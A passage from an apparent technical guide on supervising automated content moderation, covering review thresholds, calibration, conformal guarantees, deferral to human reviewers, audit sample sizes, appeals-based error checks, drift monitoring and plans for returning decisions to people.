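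The test's main weakness is that no clinicians reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, although they acknowledge that the cases an AI passes on may be harder than average. If reviewers got only 80% right, they would need to review 41.6% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5 and 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and nine of the 16 systems would pass only if a person reviewed every case. The results also depend on what counts as success. When the researchers required a sound procedure as well as the right answer, the average share of cases needing review across a range of targets rose from 53% to 70%.

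For a company sorting text, the most useful addition is the last column of the table. It gives a figure for how good reviewers must be, which the company can check on the cases those reviewers would receive. The researchers' safety margin is also worth copying. They required each threshold to beat the target by five points in the first half of the data. With that margin, 95% of the combinations of system and target passed in the second half, compared with 46% without it.

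### One policy or one for each corpus

A single supervision design for every corpus is easier to run and explain, but it can hide a failure in a small corpus. Suppose the publisher receives 80,000 English comments, 10,000 German and 10,000 Dutch. The classifier's overall error rate is 5.2%, below the 9% limit, even though it gets a fifth of the Dutch comments wrong. Excluding audits, automating every decision would cost $52,000 and having people make every decision would cost $90,000. Using the classifier alone for English, partial review for German and people for Dutch would cost $38,750.

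A threshold that works on one corpus may also fail on another. When Yadav tried the method of six narrower questions on hate speech from a different platform, its AUC for finding disputed comments fell from 0.75 to 0.52, close to chance. Bachar and colleagues' trained model reduced the reported cost for all seven LLMs they tested on text, but on videos it raised the cost above that of no review for two of the nine LLMs, even by their generous formula.

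Each separate design needs its own labelled sample, and a publisher with forty small corpora can't label thousands of comments in each. It can instead group corpora that share a language, a policy and similar sources of comments, then check each group for corpora with unusually high error rates. The cost rule and the order of the criteria can be the same everywhere. The limit should differ where the consequences of a decision do, for example if a wrong removal does more harm on a patients' forum than under a football report.

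People should normally decide every case in a new corpus at first. If they judge the comments without seeing the classifier's answers, and second labellers check a random sample of their decisions, that sample can also serve as the first test of the classifier on that corpus.

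## Setting thresholds when only uncertain cases go to people

A company that wants people to decide only the uncertain comments needs two thresholds. The software accepts comments that score below the lower one and removes those that score above the higher one. The right thresholds depend on how much harm errors do, what reviews cost, how good the reviewers are and how much they have time to read.

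### Chow's rule and the two thresholds

Computer scientists call this arrangement the reject option because the classifier declines to decide some cases. The idea goes back to early character-reading machines. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and refusals. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for refusing and related the error rate to the share of cases refused.

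*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and passing a case to a person counts as a loss of *c*, the classifier should choose "violating" when the probability of a violation is above 1 − *c*, choose "harmless" when it is below *c*, and pass on the rest. With *c* = 0.2, the classifier decides alone when one of the labels has a probability above 80%. A violation probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96, so the estimate needs to be accurate only near the thresholds.

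This version assumes both kinds of error cost the same, but the same reasoning works when the costs differ. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a comment violates the rules. Suppose a miss costs *M* = $10, a wrong removal costs *F* = $5, a review costs *r* = $0.50, and reviewers are never wrong.

| Action | Expected cost | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | *pM* | $10*p* |
| Remove | (1 − *p*)*F* | $5(1 − *p*) |
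| Review | *r* | $0.50 |

Accepting is cheaper than review when $10*p* is less than $0.50, which means *p* is below 5%. Removing is cheaper than review when $5(1 − *p*) is less than $0.50, which means *p* is above 90%. Texts with *p* between 5% and 90% should go to a person. Without reviewers, the company would need only one threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*), or 33%.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If they get a share *h* of both violating and harmless comments wrong, a review costs *r* + *h*(*pM* + (1 − *p*)*F*) on average, and the limits become:

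accept if *p* < (*r* + *hF*) / ((1 − *h*)*M* + *hF*)

remove if 1 − *p* < (*r* + *hM*) / ((1 − *h*)*F* + *hM*)

If reviewers are wrong 4% of the time, the company should accept comments with less than about a 7% chance of being a violation and remove those with more than about an 83% chance, so fewer comments go to people. The upper limit moves further because most comments near it are violations, and releasing one by mistake costs $10. If a review cost more than about $3.07, the two limits would meet at 33% and no comment would be worth reviewing.

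The break-even rule for a whole slice makes the same comparison using average costs. Comparing costs for each comment lets the company automate the easy comments in a slice that would fail the rule as a whole.

### Error against coverage

Setting the thresholds further apart sends more comments to people and leaves the classifier with easier ones. Coverage is the share of comments that the classifier decides alone. Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, with calibrated probabilities spread as follows.

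| Probability of a violation | Comments | Violating |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 8,000 | 80 |
| 5% to 7% | 400 | 24 |
| 7% to 33% | 600 | 120 |
| 33% to 83% | 500 | 300 |
| 83% to 90% | 100 | 87 |
| Over 90% | 400 | 388 |

The next table shows the effect of sending more of the uncertain cases to people. The total cost includes the reviews, the classifier's errors and the reviewers' errors, which occur in 4% of reviews.

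| Comments sent to people | Coverage | Automated errors | Error rate of automated decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 449 | 4.5% | $3,365 |
| 33% to 83% | 95% | 249 | 2.6% | $2,775 |
| 7% to 83% | 89% | 129 | 1.4% | $2,019 |
| 5% to 90% | 84% | 92 | 1.1% | $2,086 |
| All | 0% | None | None | $7,200 |

The company can choose its operating point by plotting the error rate against coverage and taking the highest coverage that keeps the error rate below its limit. A limit of 3% allows 95% coverage, and a limit of 1.5% allows 89%. With labelled data, the company should use the upper end of the error rate's confidence interval at each point.

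The curve also shows when more review stops being useful. The first 500 reviews prevent 200 automated errors and the next 600 prevent 120. Widening the band from 7%–83% to 5%–90% adds the last 500 reviews, which prevent only 37 automated errors, while the reviewers add about 20 errors of their own.

A single error rate still combines missed violations and wrong removals. When the classifier decides 89% of comments automatically, 5% of its removals are wrong and 1.2% of the comments it accepts are violations. The newspaper's limit for insults was 1%, so it would have to set its lower threshold below 5%, although that costs more.

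*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the accuracy-reject curve, which shows how a classifier's accuracy on the cases it decides changes as it passes on more cases. A company choosing between two classifiers should compare them at the same coverage (the share of cases decided), because a classifier can raise its accuracy by deciding fewer cases.

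Muric and Minton calculated these curves for simulated classifiers. They drew 10,000 probabilities, half from a cluster near 0 and half from a cluster near 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds, repeating each simulation 100 times. When perfect reviewers handled 20% of cases, the best pair reached an F1 score of about 0.93. Their distribution implies an F1 of about 0.88 with no review. Precision rose quickly with a little review and then levelled off, while recall rose more slowly.

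In a second simulation, 70% of the probabilities came from the cluster near 0, a balance closer to that of comment moderation. Reaching the same F1 took much more review. A better explanation than Muric and Minton's is that F1 doesn't count harmless comments that the classifier correctly accepts. They attribute the extra review to less confident predictions, but their two clusters are mirror images, so the classifier is equally confident in both simulations.

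They also applied the method to their company's software for deciding whether two records refer to the same thing. It reached an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed. They had no true labels for those records, so they calculated F1 from the software's own probabilities, assuming these were calibrated. Overconfident software would therefore have produced an equally high F1.

### Why thresholds fail on another corpus

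Suppose a publisher's software automatically removes comments that score above 0.9, and the publisher allows up to 10% of these removals to be wrong. On its news site, 92% of the comments above 0.9 violate the rules, so 8% of removals are wrong. On its gardening site, only 60% do, so 40% of removals are wrong, four times the limit. At the prices above, automatically removing one of those gardening comments costs $2.00 on average, while reviewing it costs $0.82.

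This can happen even if the classifier is as good at recognising abuse as before. If its recall and false positive rate are the same on both sites, a fall in prevalence from 10% to about 1.4% is enough to cause it. The table shows how the other scores would change in that case.

| Score | Violating, news site | Violating, gardening site | Cheapest action, news site | Cheapest action, gardening site |
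|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | Accept | Accept |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 30% | 5% | Review | Accept |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 70% | 23% | Review | Review |
| Over 0.9 | 92% | 60% | Remove | Review |

On the gardening site, the old thresholds remove comments that people should review and waste reviewers' time on comments that score between 0.1 and 0.5.

If the two sites differ only in prevalence, the publisher can correct each probability by converting it to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplying by the ratio of their prevalence odds. But vocabulary, policy and the groups under discussion may also differ, and the publisher can't tell from the scores whether they do.

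The general fix is to recalibrate the scores for each corpus. People label a random or stratified sample of its comments, and the publisher fits a curve that converts each score into the share of comments with that score that violate the rules. The publisher then applies the 7% and 83% limits to the converted scores.

Two common ways to fit the curve are Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, so it needs few labels but can't correct an irregular distortion. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. It can follow almost any shape, but Singh and colleagues advise having at least 200 labelled cases. Their results don't settle whether it reduces review work. Their text says it cut the share of cases sent to people by 6.8 points, but their table shows that share rising from 26% to 41% for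 one family of models.

A small sample can show that a corpus fails, but showing that it passes takes many more labels. If 30 of 50 gardening comments with scores above 0.9 are violations, the 95% interval runs from 46% to 72%, well below the 83% needed for automatic removal.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer the best when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

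Recalibration doesn't help the classifier tell comments apart. If abusive and harmless comments receive similar scores, accurate probabilities will put most of them in the middle, where people have to review them. Recalibration also doesn't help much with comments unlike anything in the sample. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, which resemble both classes, from novel ones, which resemble neither. Most classifiers learn only the boundary between the classes, so they may give an insult in an unfamiliar language a confident low score. A separate filter can send comments to a person whenever they are in a new language or contain many unknown words, whatever their score. The company can add such a filter without changing the classifier, even if it bought the classifier from someone else.

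### Confidence from language models

An LLM can give a confidence score with its answer, but the score may not be useful for setting a threshold. Gemini-3.1-Pro's scores did not work for this purpose in Chatrath and colleagues' trial on patients' records.

Another method is to ask the LLM the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) collected 20 answers per question from two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. On school mathematics problems, answers were generally more accurate when more of them agreed, and the smaller model's agreement was close to calibrated. The larger model was overconfident when its answers mostly agreed and underconfident when they didn't.

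On medical exam questions, agreement among a model's answers barely predicted whether they were right. When all 20 answers were the same, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%, and accuracy hardly varied across the lower levels of agreement. Newer and larger models may do better, and results on exam questions may not carry over to comments. But agreement was informative for the same model on one task and not on another, so a company should check any confidence signal against labels from its own corpus. Generating 20 answers per comment also costs roughly 20 times as much as generating one.

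### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a labelled sample to set thresholds with a mathematical guarantee, even if the classifier's probabilities are poor. The company gives each labelled comment a score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the true label. To keep the true label for 90% of new comments, it finds the cut-off that about 90% of these scores fall below. It then scores each possible label for a new comment the same way and keeps those within the cut-off. If one label remains, the software acts on it. If both or neither remain, a person reviews the comment.

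The method guarantees that the labels it keeps will include the true one at least 90% of the time, averaged over all comments. It can meet this target and still fail completely on the rare class. If 98% of comments are harmless, keeping the right label for 92% of them and for none of the violations gives just over 90% overall. The usual remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each class.

Singh and colleagues measured the difference on their 15 datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, card fraud and hospital readmissions. They combined seven types of classifier with three calibration settings and ran each combination ten times on each dataset, for 3,150 runs in all. With a 90% target, the standard method kept the right label for only 30.5% of the rare cases on average, and for fewer than 1% when some models predicted failures in lorries' air-pressure systems. Separate cut-offs raised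 the average to 92.2%, but also raised the share of cases sent to people from 12.5% to 38.3%.

They then added costs of 1 for a false positive, 10 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. Their cost-controlled version had an average cost of 0.313 per case. The paper gives two conflicting costs for a single well-chosen threshold without review, so the saving over that threshold is either 39% or only 8%. The paper also reports an average cost of 0.021 for a version that sends 71.9% of cases to people. That figure can't include the cost of the reviews, which alone would average 0.36 per case. The evidence for separate cut-offs is therefore much better than the evidence for the savings. Singh and colleagues add that the savings lasted only while reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

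Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, extends the method to other losses, such as the share of violations that the software accepts. Suppose a company wants that share to be at most 10% and has 199 labelled violations. It sets the lower threshold as high as it can while the software accepts no more than 19 of them, because the number accepted plus one, divided by 200, must be at most 10%.

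The guarantee holds on average over the samples the company might have drawn, so the true share of violations missed may be above 10% for the sample it did draw. The ordinary 95% interval for 19 misses in 199 reaches about 14%, so this threshold would fail the stricter test in the error budget. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of removals that are wrong.

Both methods assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labelled comments together with the new ones would make no difference to the statistics. A random sample from the same site and period meets this condition. A sample from the news site doesn't meet it for the gardening site, and last year's sample may not meet it after a policy change. If the condition isn't met, the calculation will still produce a threshold, but the 90% no longer applies. The company therefore needs labels from each corpus, just as it does for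 recalibration. Singh and colleagues also warn that the cut-off for a rare class is unstable with fewer than about 50 labelled examples of it. At 2% prevalence, finding 50 examples means labelling about 2,500 random comments.

### Modelling the reviewer as well

The formulas above use the same reviewer error rate for every comment, but a moderator may be very good at recognising sarcasm and poor at judging medical claims. Suppose two comments each have a 20% chance of violating the rules, so accepting either costs $2. If reviewers are wrong about 4% of comments like the first, reviewing it costs $0.74 and is worthwhile. If they are wrong about 30% of comments like the second, reviewing it costs $2.30, and the software should accept it. The classifier's confidence is the same for both comments, so it can't show which one to send for review.

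Learning to defer addresses this by also estimating how likely the reviewer is to be right about each text. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that, when all errors are equally serious and reviews are free, the best rule is to pass a case on if the reviewer is more likely to be right than the classifier. With several reviewers, the case goes to the one most likely to be right.

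Developers can train the classifier and the deferral rule together, or keep the classifier fixed and train only the rule (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025). Joint training can fit the classifier mainly to the cases it won't defer. A company that buys its classifier can usually train only the rule.

Either way, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, the company needs past texts with both a true label and the reviewers' own answers. Ordinary moderation logs contain only the reviewers' answers, and if the company treats those as the truth, every reviewer will always appear to be right. It could use its audit samples instead, but a new team or policy would make the estimates of reviewer accuracy out of date.

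Training can also go wrong when there are several reviewers. Montreuil and colleagues show that in one common method, an example that six of eight reviewers get right counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training, so the system learns mostly from easy cases on which everyone agrees. Another method rewards only the top-ranked correct reviewer and penalizes the other correct ones, so it may stop sending cases to a specialist in a rare subject.

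Their own method estimates each reviewer's accuracy separately. Of the methods they compared, only this one beat the classifier alone on all three real datasets, but these contained images and land-cover data rather than text. For comments, a simpler start is to measure reviewers' error rates by topic or language and use a different *h* for each.

### When reviewers have limited time

The 7% and 83% limits work only if someone is free to read every comment between them. In the earlier example, that means 1,100 reviews a day. At 90 seconds each, a moderator who reviews for seven hours gets through 280, so four moderators could handle 1,120. Singh and colleagues state that a queue is stable only if cases arrive more slowly than the reviewers together can finish them. Four moderators would barely meet this condition, and a busy day would leave a backlog.

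If there are only two moderators, the company has to narrow the band. It can do this by setting the price per review in the formulas above what it pays. The difference represents the value of the other review that the moderator could have done in the same time.

| Price per review in the formulas | Accept below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 7% | 83% |
| $1.00 | 12% | 73% |
| $2.00 | 22% | 54% |
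| $3.07 | 33% | 33% |

The company raises the price until reviewers have time for every comment in the band. As the price rises, the band narrows toward 33%, where accepting and removing a comment cost the same and a review saves the most. Muric and Minton show that a company interested only in accuracy should instead review the comments closest to 50%.

When the number of comments varies from hour to hour, fixed thresholds still create long queues at busy times and leave reviewers idle at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule that changes with the queue. They cite 2023 figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer.

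For each new post, their rule estimates the harm expected without human review, assuming the post is kept or removed according to which is likely to do less harm. It multiplies this estimate by how long people are likely to keep viewing the post. The post joins the review queue only if a weighted version of the result exceeds the estimated harm from delay, which depends on how many similar posts are waiting. A borderline post may therefore get a review when few similar posts are waiting but not when many are.

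The estimate uses the range of possible harm as well as the average. Posts of one type might all be mildly harmful, while posts of another type are usually harmless but occasionally terrible. Even if both types have the same average harm, review is worth more for the second because the reviewer can find the terrible posts. A rule based only on an average score would treat both types alike.

Lykouris and Weng prove that under their rule, the extra loss compared with an ideal system grows no faster than the square root of the time posts stay in view. If that time becomes 100 times longer, this limit rises tenfold, whereas the loss from using only software or only people can rise a hundredfold. They assume that reviewers are always right, so the proof doesn't cover tired reviewers making more mistakes when they have a backlog.

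Saketos and colleagues apply the same idea to LLMs that answer questions. Their simulation sets a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. An expert finishes a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions. Without the waiting penalty, it would be best to send an expert any question the LLM has less than a 75% chance of answering correctly. With it, their formula puts that threshold at 69% or lower, even when the queue is empty. The threshold falls as the queue grows, and when the queue is full the LLM has to answer everything.

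The simulation ran for 100,000 questions on each of three question sets. A version that treated the LLM's agreement as a calibrated probability did fairly well on the two mathematics sets. On the medical questions, its extra cost over the best possible policy was 20 to 65 times that of the best version that learned the true accuracy from experts' answers.

A system that learns from reviews gets a correct label only when it passes a case to a person. In a version that relied on simple averages, a few early reviews could make the LLM look reliable at some level of agreement when it wasn't. The system then stopped sending those cases to experts, so it received no labels that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the worst plausible accuracy until enough reviews have come in. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the queue for one post at a time whose label would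 improve later decisions. A company that recalibrates only on the comments its reviewers saw has the same problem, and should add a random sample of comments that the classifier decided alone.

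## Checking decisions after review is withdrawn

A classifier that passed its tests can still fail later because the comments, the rules and the software change. A company should withdraw human review in stages, keep checking a sample of automated decisions, and decide in advance when to bring reviewers back.

### Launching one slice at a time

At first, moderators should decide every comment as before, while the classifier records its own decisions without showing them. Second labellers then judge a random sample, because moderators also make mistakes. For insults, the newspaper's error budget requires 500 flagged comments and 2,000 unflagged ones. If the classifier flags 5% of comments, this trial must cover about 10,000 comments to produce 500 flags.

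Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a similar stage. Meta compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only after it has consistently done better than the existing methods. Meta promises to monitor each system after launch, but does not set an error limit or say what result would lead it to return decisions to human reviewers.

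A silent run can't show how readers will react to the classifier's decisions. Once software rejects comments within seconds, some people will reword an insult until it gets through. The next step is to let the classifier decide on one group of comments, preferably one where mistakes are easy to reverse. The newspaper could give it a random half of the English comments and leave the other half to moderators. If the number of successful appeals or reader reports then differs clearly between the halves, the classifier is the likely cause.

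The newspaper adds another slice only when the whole confidence interval for that slice lies within its limit.

Some limits should be built into the software. On Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of the organisation behind Wikipedia, developers planned such limits for Automoderator, a tool that undoes probable vandalism. They proposed that the code reject any threshold below a safe value, such as a 90% risk, and do nothing by default. They also wanted volunteer moderators to be able to switch the tool off quickly if false positives jumped.

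### Why the labels disappear

While moderators decide everything, every comment gets a human judgement at no extra cost. When the classifier starts to decide alone, the comments it decides no longer get a human judgement, and those are the ones the company needs to check.

Moderators still judge the uncertain comments, but the classifier's accuracy on these is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, moderators decide the 1,100 with a violation probability between 7% and 83%. If the classifier had decided those too, with a single threshold at 33%, it would have got 320 (29%) wrong. It gets only 129 (1.4%) of the other 8,900 wrong. A manager who judged the classifier by the reviewed comments would overestimate the error rate of its automated decisions about twentyfold.

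The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the automated errors doubled from 129 to 258, the 1,100 reviewed comments could look the same as before.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017, and notes that medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias. If a hospital gives the definitive test only to patients whom doctors already suspect of having a disease, it can't tell how many cases the doctors miss. The remedy is to also test some of the other patients. For a publisher, that means auditing a random sample of automated decisions, including decisions to leave comments up.

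### How large the weekly audit must be

Suppose the classifier gets 2% of its automated decisions wrong, and the company wants to notice within a week if that rate doubles. Each week it audits a random sample and raises an alarm if the number of errors reaches a set level. The levels in the table are high enough that false alarms occur in at most about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year.

| Decisions audited per week | Errors expected at 2% | Errors expected at 4% | Alarm at | Chance of noticing the doubling that week |
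|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 21% |
| 300 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 54% |
| 600 | 12 | 24 | 20 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 96% |

Checking about 600 decisions a week is a reasonable minimum. If the doubling lasts for two weeks, the chance of at least one alarm rises to 97%. At 90 seconds each, 600 judgements take 15 hours, or 30 if two people judge every comment. The number hardly depends on how many comments the site receives, so a smaller site has to check a larger share of its decisions. A site with only 700 automated decisions a week would have to check nearly all of them, and might as well keep its reviewers.

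An alarm shows that something has changed, but not by how much. Twenty errors in 600 is an error rate of 3.3%, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 5.1%. The company should label a second sample before concluding that the rate has doubled.

A single sample of all decisions can also hide a rise in misses. In the corpus with 2% violating comments, the classifier makes 1,960 wrong removals and 400 misses per 100,000 comments. If the misses doubled, the overall error rate would rise only from 2.4% to 2.8%, and the audit would probably not detect the increase. The company therefore needs separate samples of removed comments and comments left up.

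The second sample has to be larger because misses are rarer. Only 0.4% of the unflagged comments are violations, so the company would need about 2,900 a week to expect the same 12 errors. It can instead label 600 a week and accept that it will take about five weeks to notice a doubling, or read a larger share of the comments just below the threshold and weight the results.

A company that wants an alarm for each slice has to audit each one separately. Auditing twenty slices would take 12,000 judgements a week and produce about twenty false alarms a year. Most companies will have to audit the riskiest slices weekly and the others in turn.

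*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) also uses the spot checks to adjust the threshold for review. A person reviews every decision with a confidence below the threshold and a random share of the rest, say 5%. An error found in the spot check counts as 20, because about 19 others go unseen for each one found. Such an error raises the threshold, so people review more decisions. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the company wants no more than 10% of the classifier's errors to escape review, an error in the spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as one found below it.

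The guarantee holds even if the corpus changes or the confidence scores are poor. With γ for the spot-check share, η for the size of each adjustment and *n* for the expected number of errors, the share of errors that escape differs from the target by at most:

(1/η + 1/γ) / *n*

With η at 0.01 and γ at 5%, that is 120/*n*. To guarantee coming within two points of the target, the company needs 6,000 errors, which takes 300,000 decisions at a 2% error rate. That would take a month on a site with 10,000 comments a day. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and offer a version that instead limits wrong decisions as a share of all decisions.

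In the researchers' tests, which included sorting news articles by political leaning, the share of errors that went uncaught was generally close to the target. But they assumed that the person checking is always right, so in practice any error that a moderator fails to recognise goes uncounted.

### Successful appeals as a lower bound

Appeals can't replace the audit, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that appeals can prove a company has missed its target. When an appeal succeeds, the company admits that the removal was wrong. There are therefore at least as many wrong removals as successful appeals, however few people appeal.

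Let *D* be the number of automated removals, *R* the number reversed on appeal, *b* the largest share of wrong removals that the company said it would accept, and ε the share of reversals that were themselves mistaken. The company has exceeded its budget if:

(1 − ε)*R* / *D* > *b*

In one example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals with an error budget of 3%, or 30,000 wrong removals. It reverses 47,000 removals on appeal, or 4.7%. To claim that it met the target, the platform would have to argue that it wrongly granted more than 17,000 of those appeals, or 36.2%.

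The company needn't wait for the last appeal, because the number of reversals can only grow. The 3% budget is used up once 64% of the 47,000 reversals have arrived. If there were 150,000 reversals, 20% of them would use it up.

The argument rests on several assumptions, which the company can check in its records:

- Every reversal must belong to one of the million removals, and count only once. A tally of all reversals in March would include removals from February.
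- The person hearing the appeal must apply the same rule to the same evidence. If the company restores comments out of goodwill, or because the author supplied new context, the reversal doesn't show that the removal was wrong.
- The company must have fixed the budget before it saw the results, as a limit for this set of removals. A long-term average or an aspiration doesn't count.

Agarwal and colleagues expect mismatched records to be the most common reason for an apparent breach, so a company should rule that out first.

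A low number of successful appeals doesn't show that few removals were wrong. In the 2% example, 55% of the removals were wrong. If authors successfully appeal one in ten of these, the company reverses 5.5% of its removals, which is well within a budget of 15%. The check would reveal the breach only if authors successfully appealed more than 27% of the wrong removals. A company could also lower the count by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any mistakes.

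Sometimes the check can't find a breach. For example, if authors can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can never exceed a 3% budget. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to report such a slice as uninformative instead of clean.

To judge the classifier, a company has to compare two figures with the budget: the number of reversals and the highest number of wrong removals consistent with its audit. Comparing these figures with each other only checks the audit and the records. If the classifier gets worse and the audit measures this correctly, the audit's upper limit rises too, so reversals above that limit would mean that the audit or the records are faulty.

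Reader reports give a similar bound on misses. Suppose the platform removes 140,000 more items only after readers report them. Even if all its 1,000,000 automated removals were right, its recall could be no higher than 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 88%, so it could not meet a 95% target. This calculation holds only if the million includes every violation the platform removed without a reader report. If the count omits another team's removals, the calculated maximum will be too low.

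Agarwal and colleagues criticise the EU's reporting rules for not requiring companies to declare targets, which leaves no target to judge their results against. They propose that companies publish a target for each slice beforehand, as well as the numbers of reversals and confirmed misses. They concede that companies would be tempted to choose lax targets, and suggest making them publish the targets they use internally.

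The argument is logically sound, but Agarwal and colleagues have not tested it on data. They accept that the check would be useless if reversals usually fell far below the budget, which is likely wherever few people appeal. Still, a company with a written error budget already has both numbers, so the check takes almost no extra work.

### Signs that the corpus has changed

Audits take days, while software can monitor incoming comments continuously. The company can use signals from this monitoring to decide when to audit more, as long as it knows what each signal misses.

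| Signal | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | More comments near or above the threshold | New rules or meanings that leave the scores unchanged |
| Share of unknown words | New slang, names and spellings | Familiar words with new meanings |
| Mix of languages | Comments in a language nobody has tested | Changes within a language |
| Disagreement with a second classifier | Comments that one of the two misjudges | Mistakes that both make |
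| Log of model and policy updates | A known reason to test again | Changes that a vendor doesn't announce |

A common measure for the first signal is the population stability index. For each band of scores, the company multiplies the change in its share of comments by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then adds up the results. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) mentions 0.2 as the usual limit. Suppose the shares of comments with low, medium and high scores change from 80%, 15% and 5% to 70%, 20% and 10%. The index is only 0.06, even though the share with high scores has doubled. A moderation team should therefore also track the share above its threshold directly.

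Solozobov tested several signals on 1.37 million loan records. When he changed which loans counted as bad but not the applicants' details, none of the signals changed, which was inevitable because they don't use the outcomes. The signals would not warn a newspaper that had changed its rule on swearing either. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) likewise found that standard monitoring missed weaknesses in a classifier of survey answers.

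False alarms are common too. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test found a highly significant change in the data, but none of the changes mattered in practice. With enough comments, even a trivial shift is statistically significant.

New vocabulary can mislead a classifier. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined term of the same meaning. Six of the 20 models they tested changed their answer more than 10% of the time. Counting unknown words would help detect such terms, but not familiar words that have taken on new meanings. "Gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult in Britain, and some anti-vaccine groups call themselves "dinner parties", an example from the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board, which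 reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says platforms must audit how well their systems recognise coded language.

Accuracy may also decline as a classifier ages. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. Di Bonaventura and colleagues report that GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful Reddit posts fell from 0.76 for posts from 2017 to 0.60 for posts from 2022, and they attribute such declines to changing language. But the share of hateful posts in their test set also fell, from about 50% to 29%, judging by the scores of a model that never labelled anything hateful. If so, GPT-4o's recall stayed at about 81%, its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%, and most of the fall in F1 came from hateful posts being rarer.

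Updates are the easiest changes to handle because the company usually knows about them. It can keep a set of labelled comments and test each new model version on them before switching to it. After a policy change, people must first relabel the comments. The company should also replace some of them regularly, since an old set doesn't include new language.

### Returning decisions to people

Before launch, the company should write down its error limits and the conditions for returning a slice to human review. For the newspaper's English comments, those conditions might look like this.

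| What happens | What the newspaper does |
|---|---|
| The weekly audit of 600 finds 20 or more errors | People check all removals while labellers judge a second sample |
| The two samples together fail the error budget | People decide the slice again |
| Successful appeals exceed the budget for wrong removals | People check all removals at once |
| Removals in an hour reach three times the usual number | The software hides comments until a person confirms each removal |
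| The model or the policy changes | The classifier runs silently until it passes again |

A named person should have the power to stop the classifier without asking the team that built it. After a slice returns to human review, the classifier must pass the original test on a new sample before it decides alone again.

All of this requires enough moderators. In the example with 10,000 comments a day, four moderators decide the 1,100 uncertain ones, and the classifier removes 500 and accepts 8,400. The site needs six moderators to check the removals as well, and 36 to decide every comment. A site that has cut its team to four therefore can't return to full human review, even if its plan calls for it.

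The plan should therefore state which decisions return to human review first and who will make them. If the main problem is wrong removals, it is sensible to start with removals, because there are few of them to review. A sudden rise in missed violations is harder to handle, because they are scattered among thousands of accepted comments. The newspaper might then have moderators read only the threads with the most abuse, and close others until the classifier works again.

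Moderators also need practice. A team that has judged only uncertain comments for a year may be slow or inconsistent when it has to review ordinary ones again. Taking turns at the weekly audit keeps moderators familiar with the full range of comments and the current rules.

Human reviewers' accuracy also needs regular checks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an experiment with three people who labelled images and whose accuracy varied over time. A system that took this variation into account when deciding which images to give them was between 0.9 and 3 points more accurate than one that didn't. If a newspaper hasn't measured its moderators' error rate since before launch, it may return a slice to moderators who now make more mistakes than the classifier.

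## What Meta's and TikTok's published figures show

Meta and TikTok rely heavily on software to moderate posts, and both publish figures on how often their removals are correct. Meta's figures cover a period in which it replaced many human reviewers with LLMs. They suggest that wrong removals did not become more common overall, but they contain little information about the violations Meta's systems miss.

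### Meta's precision since 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would raise the confidence threshold its software must meet before removing a post. Eleven months later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide precision figures. More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

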